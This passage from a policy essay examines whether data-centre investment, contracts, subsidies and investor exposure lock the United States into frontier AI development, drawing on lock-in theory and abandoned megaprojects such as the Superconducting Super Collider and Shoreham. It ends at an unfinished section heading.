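Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) extended the theory from single products to whole economies. He argued that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them had developed together, so each protected the other from change. Karen Seto, Unruh and colleagues divided the problem into three parts in *Carbon Lock-In* (2016).

Physical lock-in comes from power stations, pipelines and roads, which last for decades and are cheap to keep using once somebody has paid for them. Puffert considers this the least interesting form of path dependence because it ends when the equipment wears out. Lock-in lasts much longer when the parts have to fit one another. More than half of the world's railways use a track width that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. None of the original track or rolling stock is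 still in use, but each replacement had to fit the equipment already there. Spain's track width differs from France's, and the estimated $5 billion cost of converting has kept Spain from changing it.

Institutional lock-in comes from laws, regulators, subsidies and contracts. Seto and colleagues stress that, unlike the other kinds, it is often deliberate, because companies that benefit from the existing system lobby for rules that protect it. But it can also arise without lobbying. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's communication channels and internal codes to durable machinery. If a regulator's staff have spent 20 years learning to license one kind of power plant, their expertise loses value when the industry changes. David also emphasises that people coordinate by expecting others to carry on as before, which leads them to carry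 on as before themselves.

Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and norms. A family that moves 20 miles from the nearest office needs a car, and after a few years it may stop considering any other way to travel, even if a railway opens nearby. The three kinds of lock-in support one another, since drivers vote for roads and new roads lead to more distant suburbs.

Even in combination, existing plants, rules and habits can change faster than one might expect. Coal produced about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and in September 2024 the country closed its last coal-fired power station, which had opened in the 1960s. Carbon taxes and stricter pollution rules made coal unprofitable, and natural gas and wind replaced most of it. Without such good substitutes, the same policies would have cost far more. Britain's coal plants, and the rules and habits around them, had existed for generations,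 and they delayed the change but didn't prevent it.

### Three American projects that Congress or the states stopped

The United States has also abandoned large projects after spending heavily on them.

| Project | Spent by the end | How far it got | Main reasons for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic transport, an airliner by Boeing; stopped in 1971 | About $1 billion, mostly federal | Neither prototype finished | Sonic booms, airport noise, fears for the atmosphere, doubts about profits |
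| Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas; stopped in 1993 | About $2 billion | Almost 15 miles of a 54-mile tunnel | Cost estimates up from $4.4 billion to over $11 billion, the federal deficit, little foreign money |
| Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island; given up in 1989 | About $6 billion | Finished, and tested at low power | County and state governments' refusal to take part in evacuation plans |

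To decide whether to finish a project like these, let V be its value when complete, R the remaining cost, S the sale value of what exists, and C the cost of shutting down. Finishing the project is worthwhile if

V − R > S − C.

The money already spent is a sunk cost, so it is left out. For the collider, the remaining cost, R, was about $9 billion, and Congress set aside roughly $640 million for the shutdown. If the half-dug tunnel had no resale value, a member of Congress should have voted to finish only if the collider was worth more than about $8.4 billion. The $2 billion already spent mattered only because it had reduced the remaining bill from $11 billion to $9 billion.

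Past spending can be a stronger argument when a project is nearly complete, because R is then small. The supersonic airliner was far from complete, and production would have needed billions more after the prototypes. Airlines had reserved more than 100 of the planes, and Boeing and the unions lobbied hard for the project. But Senator William Proxmire and environmental groups persuaded Congress that much of the public would suffer the noise so that a few passengers could save a few hours.

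The House of Representatives reversed its position two months later and voted to revive the airliner. By then Boeing was laying off its workers, and its chairman said that a restart would cost at least $500 million. The Senate refused to fund it. A decision to stop can therefore also create lock-in, since restarting becomes harder once skilled workers have left.

Shoreham is the more surprising case, because almost all the construction money had already been spent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required evacuation plans for the areas around nuclear plants. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that nobody could evacuate that part of Long Island safely and refused to help with a plan, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, fought for years before agreeing to transfer the plant to the state for one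 dollar, in return for higher electricity rates that passed most of the loss to its customers. The reactor was worth very little to the company if it couldn't run it, and the prospect of compensation made giving up more attractive than continuing to fight.

These three projects were chosen because they were abandoned, so we can't infer from them how often projects are abandoned despite heavy spending. Many others survived. In 1981 Senator Jeremiah Denton defended the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the South, arguing that it would be unconscionable to stop after investing $1.1 billion. The government finished it in 1984 for nearly $2 billion. Politicians do find such arguments persuasive, even though economists consider them a mistake.

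Comparing the abandoned projects with similar ones that continued is more informative. Britain and France developed their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, under a treaty they had signed in 1962. A new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty had no cancellation clause and lawyers warned that France could claim large damages. Concorde went into service in 1976, and airlines flew only 14. The two airliners fit an image that Jedlička repeats from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The treaty had made it expensive for Britain to withdraw, while the United States had made no comparable commitment to its own airliner.

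In June 1993, the House kept the space station by a single vote, four months before it killed the collider. Both projects had already cost billions and both had grown more expensive, so the amount already spent doesn't explain the different outcomes. Partners and contracts explain them fairly well. Europe, Japan and Canada had formally joined the station project, so cancelling it would have broken an international agreement as well as upset contractors, whereas the collider had attracted very little foreign money.

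### When investment locks in a course

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) applies this theory to AI, including path dependence among the mechanisms that could amplify AI's harm to the environment. The paper draws on a literature review and six interviews, and it says the size of such risks is uncertain. High spending alone does not show that an industry is locked in. The cases suggest six conditions to look for, each paired with a question about AI.

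| Condition | A case that illustrates it | What to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing costs much less than it is worth | Old power stations that are cheap to run | How soon will the equipment wear out or become obsolete? |
| The parts work only with one another | Railway track and wheels | Could companies use the same chips and buildings for something else? |
| Each adoption still makes the next more attractive | Typists and keyboards | Have the gains from wider use begun to level off? |
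| There is no acceptable substitute | Coal in Britain, before other sources could replace it | Could existing models do most of the work? |
| Nobody can organise a change and recover the cost | Britain's coal wagons | Who would compensate those who lose? |
| Supporters can make stopping very expensive, and opponents have no veto | Concorde, in contrast to Shoreham | Who can withhold permits, electricity or money? |

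The last two conditions depend more on politics than on engineering, and they best distinguished the projects that continued from those that stopped. A legislature can also change them most easily. It can avoid contracts that promise companies large damages, keep its power to refuse permits, or compensate those who lose out, as New York State in effect did at Shoreham. The physical conditions are harder to change once companies have built something, though they weaken as equipment ages.

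The same investment can lock in one course of action without locking in another. A hospital that has reorganised its radiology department around an AI model may be locked in to running that model, because it has retrained its staff and no longer has enough people to read every scan without it. But the hospital doesn't need anyone to train a more capable model next year. A government could therefore be able to halt frontier training at a cost that voters would accept, even if it found it almost impossible to switch off existing AI systems. The costs of halting training would fall mainly on AI developers, their suppliers and their investors, who have paid for equipment expecting each generation of models to be larger than the last.

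## What the data-centre build-out commits the country to

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) estimates that they plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year and expects about $1 trillion in 2027. Most of the money goes into data centres for AI. How far this commits the country to AGI depends on what else companies could do with the equipment if they stopped developing models more capable than any that exist.

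### What companies have bought and promised

Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

Companies have also promised to buy far more than they have paid for. A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for equipment, electricity or buildings that the seller has not yet delivered. Sean (2026) explains in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that these promises stay off the balance sheet until delivery and that the big buyers count them differently. Alphabet reported $924 billion of them at the end of September, more than four years of capital spending at its present rate. Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара* (2026) put the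 figure at $811 billion in June, nearly $500 billion more than in March. Only about a quarter of the June total was short-term, and some of it was for things like content licences.

*AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (Murugaboopathy) also puts the leases that Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had signed but not yet begun, mostly for data centres, at $1.09 trillion in August, nearly four times the lease liabilities on their balance sheets. Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026) puts the total at about $1.3 trillion by November.

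AI developers have signed their own contracts for computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730 billion of these contracts to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic.

Adding all these figures together could count the same dollar several times, because OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power and Oracle uses the money to pay its landlords and chip suppliers. AIStockWire also counts contracts at face value, including optional maximum amounts. Some of these commitments are evidently easier to leave than headlines make them appear. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is committed to spending $1.4 trillion, but by February 2026 the company was aiming for roughly $600 billion through 2030, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI has contracted ten gigawatts of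 capacity in the United States years ahead of schedule, but it has also pulled back from projects in Texas, Britain and Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

### What each part is worth without frontier training

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, models the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt AI data centre. It assumes that chips and other IT equipment last four years, and that buildings, power equipment and cooling last 15. It cites estimates that IT equipment makes up 70% to 80% of a new site's cost.

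The table combines their figures with those from company filings. The last column assumes a law that stops frontier training in the United States but lets companies keep running existing models.

| Part | Scale | Useful life | Other uses | Who loses if only frontier training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 70–80% of a site's cost | 3 to 6 years | Running existing models, some scientific computing | Owners of the newest chips; Nvidia and other suppliers, through lost orders |
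| Buildings and cooling | Most of the other 20–30% | 7 to 40 years | Almost any large-scale computing | Developers of half-built sites, and their lenders |
| Power plants and grid connections | Ten gigawatts for OpenAI's American contracts alone | Decades | Homes and factories, if power lines reach them | Plant owners and utilities, and sometimes the utilities' other customers |
| Chip factories | $165 billion for TSMC's Arizona plans | Decades for buildings, less for tools | Chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers | Chipmakers and the firms that equip them |
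| Compute contracts and leases | $1.57 trillion and $1.3 trillion, with overlap | Often about 6 years for contracts; 15 to 19 for Oracle's leases | Serving customers, or subletting | AI developers; their suppliers if they can't pay |
| Debt | $125 billion of long-term debt at Alphabet | Years to decades | None | Shareholders first, then lenders |

Companies disagree about how quickly chips lose their value. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. Nvidia's H100 chips rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023. Two years later they were still useful but rented for only $2 to $3. Resale prices from normal years would be a poor guide to what chips would sell for after a halt, because many owners would be selling at once.

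A site with a working power supply may be easier to sell than the chips inside it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a new power source took an average of five years to connect to the American grid in 2023, and that buyers wait more than two years for a large transformer. If a data centre closes early, though, the local utility's other customers could end up paying for power lines that nobody needs. To limit this risk, Ohio's regulators in 2025 made new large data centres in one utility's area pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it.

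The owners of chip factories have other customers waiting. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that AI has taken so much memory and storage capacity that prices have risen for computers and game consoles. A memory maker that lost AI orders would earn less per chip, but it could sell to the computer and console markets again.

Contracts are harder to get out of. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. They include minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computers, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. A law against frontier training would probably not release Anthropic from these contracts, because the company could still lawfully use the computers to serve customers. OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so outsiders mostly don't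 know what it would owe.

If an AI developer failed, its suppliers would bear the losses. Oracle's new leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and the company has warned that they may not match its customers' contracts. A recent OpenAI contract with another supplier lasts only six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). Meta has passed some of its own risk to investors, who own 80% of its large projects in Louisiana and Texas. It can leave the Louisiana site after four years, but it has promised the investors a capped payment if the site has lost too much value by then.

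### The loss if only training stops

Chips that train a frontier model one month can answer customers' questions the next, so the build-out could commit the country to large-scale computing without committing it to AGI.

Suppose a company spends $50 billion on a site. It writes off the $30 billion spent on chips evenly over five years and the other $20 billion over 15 years.

| Years since opening | Value left in chips | Value left in everything else | Total |
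|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 | $24 billion | $18.7 billion | $42.7 billion |
| 3 | $12 billion | $16 billion | $28 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $13.3 billion | $13.3 billion |

If the government steps in after three years, $28 billion is still at stake, and the other $22 billion is gone whatever the policy. If the government bans all use of the site, nobody wants the chips, and a buyer pays half of book value for everything else, the company recovers $8 billion and loses the other $20 billion.

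If the government bans only frontier training, the loss is

V × (t × f + (1 − t) × g),

where V is the value left, t is the share of the site that did frontier training, f is the fraction of its value which that share loses, and g is the fraction that the rest loses. Take t as 40%. If customers rent the freed capacity at half its former value and nothing else changes, f is 0.5, g is 0 and the loss is $5.6 billion. If instead the freed capacity stands idle, and the glut cuts the value of the rest by 30%, f is 1, g is 0.3 and the loss is about $16 billion.

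So a halt to training could cost about a quarter as much as closing the site, or nearly as much as closing it, depending on demand for computing power for other uses. A halt would cost the least while computing power is scarce.

Equipment loses value with age, but waiting doesn't reduce the total at stake if companies keep buying more. Suppose all four big firms spend 65% of their capital budgets on servers, as Alphabet does on its technical infrastructure, and write them off over five years. The servers they bought from 2024 to 2026 would have a book value of about $785 billion at the end of 2026, with about 60% of it from 2026 purchases. The estimate is probably too high for Amazon, which also spends heavily on warehouses, but the total would keep growing as long as spending does.

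### What AI companies use their compute for

The 40% in the example comes from OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with Nvidia, which included two gigawatts of capacity for training models and three for running them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). This was only one agreement, and plans can change.

The balance between developing models and serving users used to be very different. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research money paid for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Schön and colleagues cite a projection that a single frontier training run will cost over $1 billion by 2027, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions that companies are now spending.

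OpenAI's costs for running its models then quadrupled in 2025, which would bring Epoch's $2 billion figure to about $8 billion. The company's revenue of $13 billion and reported adjusted gross margin of 33% imply a similar amount, about $8.7 billion in direct product costs. If spending on running models keeps growing faster than spending on research, the build-out will depend less and less on frontier training.

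Alphabet's managers, by contrast, say that compute goes first to developing AGI and then to Search, YouTube and cloud customers, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of an earnings call with a summary in Chinese. They gave no percentages, so AGI research could still use a minority of the chips, but the order suggests that Alphabet would cut it last if chips ran short.

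The division in these figures between training and running models is also too sharp. Much of the work in reinforcement learning, for example, is running the model on practice tasks. AI companies also use coding agents in their own research, so a data centre that stopped all training could still contribute to the next frontier model by running the agents that design it. If AI systems take over more of the research, a law that restricts only training runs will not cover a growing share of the work. A company could also move its chips back to training soon after a halt ended.

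### Whether the debts require better models

Some people accept that data centres have other uses but doubt that those uses can pay for them. Investors lent money expecting AI to become much more capable and therefore much more valuable. They argue that if progress stops, borrowers will default, and that no government will risk this, so the debt behind the build-out would lock in AGI.

The sums behind the data-centre build-out are large enough to take the commitment seriously. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). In the third quarter the company spent $9.1 billion more than its businesses brought in, and raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss,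 ad slowdown* (2026).

Neoclouds, which rent AI chips to developers, are at greater risk than Alphabet. Gerke, in *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung*, cites a Gartner estimate that they need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to justify their planned investments. Gartner expects AI providers to earn at most $3.6 trillion in that time. The forecast does not include a halt to frontier training, so on these figures many of the investments would fail even without one. Many of the planned data centres may also never be built, in which case there would be no loans to repay for them.

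In the Carnegie model, raising a finished site's revenue by 5% adds about 8.5% to its lifetime value. If a fall in revenue has a roughly proportional effect, losing 20% of revenue would remove about a third of the value. A site worth $10 billion would then be worth $6.6 billion. If its owner had borrowed $8 billion against it, the owner would lose its entire $2 billion stake and the lenders would lose up to $1.4 billion.

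It is less clear that a halt to training would reduce revenue that much. Customers would still have models that most businesses have barely begun to use. AI companies could stop paying for the largest training runs, which they now need partly because a competitor's better model would take their customers. Meta says its Muse model is now very expensive to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year and to profit from it once the products that use it have grown. A halt might still allow that kind of work.

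But today's level of revenue wouldn't be enough for many borrowers, because they borrowed against much higher forecasts. Google Cloud has $561 billion of signed orders and expects to turn more than 55% of them into revenue within two years. One of its largest customers, though, is Anthropic, which needs to grow a lot to pay its bills. Some of the money is even tied directly to AGI. The Decoder reports that Amazon will invest $35 billion of its promised $50 billion in OpenAI only if OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

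The objection is correct that a halt would cause large losses, especially for neoclouds and their lenders. But repaying the debts doesn't depend only on better models, since wider use and lower operating costs would also help. The government could also choose to let some lenders lose money. The big four firms have other profitable businesses and would probably survive.

### What is left after a crash

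If a data centre's owner defaults, a creditor or a new owner who gets it cheaply will keep it running as long as revenue covers the running costs. In the Carnegie model, electricity costs less than 5% of revenue, so the data centre's prices could fall a long way before it made sense to switch off the chips.

In earlier railway and telecom build-outs, the original investors lost a great deal, but the physical networks stayed in use. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of American railway track went into receivership, and most of the trains kept running. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone then needed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002 with $22 billion of assets on its books, and a Singaporean company later bought most of the company for $250 million. Cheap fibre then carried the growth of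 internet video.

Data centres will leave less behind than railways did, because chips make up most of their cost and wear out or become obsolete within a few years. In the $50 billion example, only the buildings, power equipment and cooling have any book value after five years. Gerke cites an estimate that AI infrastructure spending could reach 3.6% of American GDP, a larger share than nineteenth-century railway building. Britain's railway boom took roughly 7% of national income in 1847, but much of that money went into embankments and tunnels that trains still use. To stay at the frontier, AI companies have to replace most of their equipment every few years. Each purchase is a new decision, which makes the build-out easier to redirect than a railway network.

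### How chips favour some kinds of research

The chips might still commit researchers to one way of building AI. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay. She argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software that happen to exist, even if another idea is better.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Neural networks became the field's dominant method only after 2012, when researchers began training them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in videos. A year later another group trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

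Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. A method that needs many small, irregular steps runs badly on them. Researchers can then run fewer experiments with it and publish fewer good results, so chip designers have no reason to support it. This is the same kind of increasing returns as in Arthur's model. In 2019 the Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard gave the example of capsule networks, a new design for recognising images that ran poorly on existing chips because some of its operations didn't suit them.

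This effect probably favours neural networks much more than it favours AGI. Scientists use the same chips to predict the shapes of proteins and forecast the weather, and LeCun's alternative to language models also relies on neural networks. If a government wanted companies to build narrower neural networks, the existing hardware would already be suitable, but much of the investment would be of little help in building systems based on explicit logical rules.

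Some chips are becoming more specialised. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced one that can run only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The more of these chips companies buy, the harder it will be for them to switch to other designs. But chips last only a few years, so they can't tie the field to one design for long. The software researchers have written for the chips, and their experience with it, may last much longer, just as typists' training outlasted their typewriters.

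### The slowdown in building

Companies are having trouble building data centres as fast as they planned. Capacity under construction in the United States fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 a year later, the first decline since 2020, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited in *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* (Business Report). Companies had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts to open in 2026, but only about five were under construction when analysts at Sightline Climate checked. Sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build, so much of the remaining capacity could not have opened on time.

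Data-centre projects continued to run into problems through the autumn. At least 47 large projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, and analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned projects credible. Goldman Sachs is less pessimistic and expects about half of planned capacity to materialise in the near term.

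The causes are partly physical. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, grid limits, slow permits and local opposition. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which a company uses to protect itself when events outside its control prevent it from fulfilling a contract.

Money has also become harder to raise, because interest rates have risen and investors are more doubtful about AI infrastructure. Shares in CoreWeave, a large neocloud, lost almost a quarter of their value in one week of October, and OpenAI postponed its initial public offering. Construction delays can make the finances worse, because some customers may cancel. Stronger companies can still borrow. Oracle said in November that it had all the funding it needed for its current round of investment, including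 the sites for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

Capital spending has kept rising despite this, largely because so much of it goes on chips. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion only because suppliers delivered capacity late. If buildings fall too far behind, companies could have chips with nowhere to plug them in. But demand for finished space was strong at the end of 2025, when only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant. The slowdown therefore seems to reflect problems with supply and finance more than a lack of customers, although the lenders doubt whether those customers will still be there in five years.

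The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues in Mint that a slowdown in construction would also slow the development of new models. If companies have less computing power to sell, he expects investors to insist that they use more of it to earn money and less for training. This is plausible for companies that depend on outside finance but less convincing for Alphabet, which puts AGI research ahead of its customers. Even Alphabet may have to listen to its investors, though, now that it spends more than it takes in. Its shares fell by more than 10% after the third-quarter results.

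Postponing a data centre is much cheaper than abandoning one. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $543 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. The cost is this low partly because chips usually arrive at the end of construction and the owner has not yet paid for most of them. A crude scaling to the ten gigawatts OpenAI has contracted gives about $54 billion, which is less than the four big firms now spend in a month.

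## Subsidies, financial interests and public opposition

An AI company can tolerate a delay to one data centre, but it would fight a law that delayed all of them. Governments have given companies more reason to fight such a law by offering tax breaks, quick permits and federal land, which make data centres more profitable. Owners can then spend some of the profit on keeping those benefits. The building boom has also angered many nearby residents, whose opposition began to succeed in 2026.

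### How a benefit creates its defenders

In 1993 the political scientist Paul Pierson explained how government programmes generate political support for their own survival, a process called policy feedback. Recipients make plans that depend on a benefit, so they have a strong reason to organise when someone threatens it. The taxpayers who fund it each lose very little, and most don't notice. A politician who tries to cut the benefit therefore faces determined opposition from recipients and gets little support from taxpayers.

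Pierson used this to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut welfare much less than they had hoped. When Reagan proposed lower Social Security benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate condemned the idea 96–0. Thatcher had more success against an earnings-related state pension that Britain had introduced only in 1978, because few people had retired on it yet and so it had few defenders.

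Most federal incentives for AI are also recent, which should make them easier to withdraw. But their main recipients were already among the richest companies in the world and didn't need decades to build a lobby. Policy feedback can also work against a policy. If a policy harms people who can see the source of the harm, such as residents of a town next to a row of gas turbines, it creates organised opponents as well as supporters.

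### What governments reward

The tax law that Donald Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% saves $2.1 billion in the first year, compared with $420 million under the standard schedule. The standard schedule would eventually allow the same deductions, so the company mainly benefits by taking them sooner. At an interest rate of 8%, that is worth about $260 million, or 2.6% of the servers' price.

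State governments often give more. More than 30 states exempt data centres from sales tax. A 6% exemption on $10 billion of servers is worth $600 million, and the owner receives the exemption again each time it replaces the servers. Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and the state has agreed to let the biggest investors keep it until as late as 2050. Texas raised its forecast of what its exemption would cost in 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

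These exemptions probably affect where companies build more than how much they build. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment that received the exemption would not have come to the state without it. Much of that investment would presumably have gone to another state that offered an exemption.

The table sorts the main measures by what they reward.

| Measure | Main terms | What it rewards |
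|---|---|---|
| Equipment write-off, July 2025 | Full deduction in the first year | Equipment of any kind, including computing capacity |
| Research write-off, July 2025 | Immediate deduction for research done in the United States | Research in any field, including work on frontier models |
| Permitting order, July 2025 | Faster environmental reviews and access to federal land for AI sites that need over 100 megawatts | Computing capacity, for training or for running models |
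| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | More than 90 recommended federal actions, with no target for AGI | AI in general, and computing capacity |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | National laboratories' data and supercomputers for scientific AI | AI for science, and computing capacity |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits, and threats to withhold broadband money | AI in general, including frontier developers |
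| State sales-tax exemptions | No sales tax on servers and other equipment | Computing capacity |

None of these measures pays a company specifically to train a more capable model. The federal government could therefore halt frontier training without repealing any of them, and most beneficiaries would keep most of the benefit. The beneficiaries might still oppose a halt, because the subsidies are worth less if the companies need fewer servers.

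The industry has had less success with state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99–1. Trump's December order sets up a team of federal lawyers to challenge the laws in court, but he can't annul them himself. The order also asks for a bill to override state AI laws, excluding most rules about data centres.

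### Revenue and shareholders

AI companies would have large financial interests to defend even without subsidies. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Revenue for the first half was $16.3 billion (Nairametrics, *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT*, 2026), so Anthropic took in more from July to September than in the previous six months. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but most of this came from a rise in the estimated value of securities that could convert into its shares. Its operating loss was $693 million.

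OpenAI, which had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, was seeking $30 billion from private investors in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It was the largest initial public offering in history, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed just over $97 that day, even though American share indices were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). At the offer price, voters could own as much as $16 billion of shares through this allocation.

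These shareholders have a reason to oppose limits on AI but almost no power to make Anthropic develop it faster. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while an independent trust can elect most of the board. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing to pace training and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The voting structure makes that promise easier to keep, but the founders also own shares, and the company still has to pay for computing power it has committed to buy.

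Many more Americans are exposed to AI through index funds. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, nearly all of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500. A pension fund with half its money in that index had about a sixth of its assets in those companies. If a halt to frontier training cut their share prices by 30%, the fund would lose about 5%. Pension funds have survived worse, including in 2022, when the whole index fell by 19%.

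A wider crash would be much more serious. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, until recently the second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash like the one after the dot-com boom would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. But her estimate was for a fall in the whole market, which a halt to training would not necessarily cause.

AI investment has also supported economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates how much the economy depended on this investment, because much of the equipment was imported and statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP. Furman also noted that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have helped other industries.

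Data-centre spending adds to economic growth only while it is rising, so it would stop contributing once it levelled off, even at a trillion dollars a year. Spending will level off at some point under any policy.

### Whether Washington would accept the losses

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested the federal government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips, meaning taxpayers would cover some of the losses if borrowers couldn't pay. She withdrew the remark within hours. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI", since other companies would replace any that failed.

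A few days earlier, however, OpenAI had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. This would have made taxpayers pay part of the cost of building, though it would not have been a bailout. Promises of no bailout are also easy to make before a crisis. If investors stop believing these promises, they will lend more to AI companies, and a later government will find it harder to let those companies fail.

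Trump's tariffs give some idea of how markets can influence a government, though in this case they changed the size and timing of his policy more than its direction. After he announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, the S&P 500 fell about 12% in four trading days and government borrowing costs rose sharply. A week after the announcement, he suspended the higher rates for most countries. But he kept a 10% tariff on most imports, and average tariffs stayed far above their previous level.

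A sudden halt to all AI development might meet the same resistance. A halt to frontier training that let companies keep selling existing models would probably cause a smaller fall in share prices, and the government could announce it months ahead. Financial exposure is a good reason to expect a president to hesitate, and perhaps to compensate some investors. But it is far from proof that no president would go ahead, particularly after an accident that had already driven share prices down.

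### Inevitability as a sales argument

The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI attracts investment and can keep investors paying for chips even when current products disappoint them. Officials can also use that promise to justify putting AI ahead of other goals. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres because he doubted that people would ever coordinate to stop climate change and thought AI had a better chance of solving it. AI Now says the government has become the industry's "chief enabler" and argues that even warnings of catastrophe help the industry, because they make AI systems look all-powerful.

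Anthropic's share prospectus fits this description quite well. Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reports that the prospectus warns of misuse and loss of control, and also tells investors that AI able to exceed the best human experts will "become widely available within a few years".

AI Now based its 2025 argument partly on the view that existing models were shallow, and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Later evidence weakens that part of the argument. Customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion in nine months for existing models, which is hard to explain as a response to claims about the future. Anthropic also risks lawsuits if its prospectus misleads investors, and the prospectus warns that its revenue won't keep growing at the same rate.

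Investors are still paying mostly for growth that hasn't happened. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. So AI Now is right that belief in much more capable AI supports the industry's finances. But investors only have to believe that AI will be very profitable. The claim that its development is unstoppable matters more to officials, because it gives them a reason not to try to stop it.

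A historical example that AI Now itself gives is somewhat reassuring on that point. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised major advances in AI and gained support because of fear of Japan. Washington wound it down after disappointing results.

### What the election money bought

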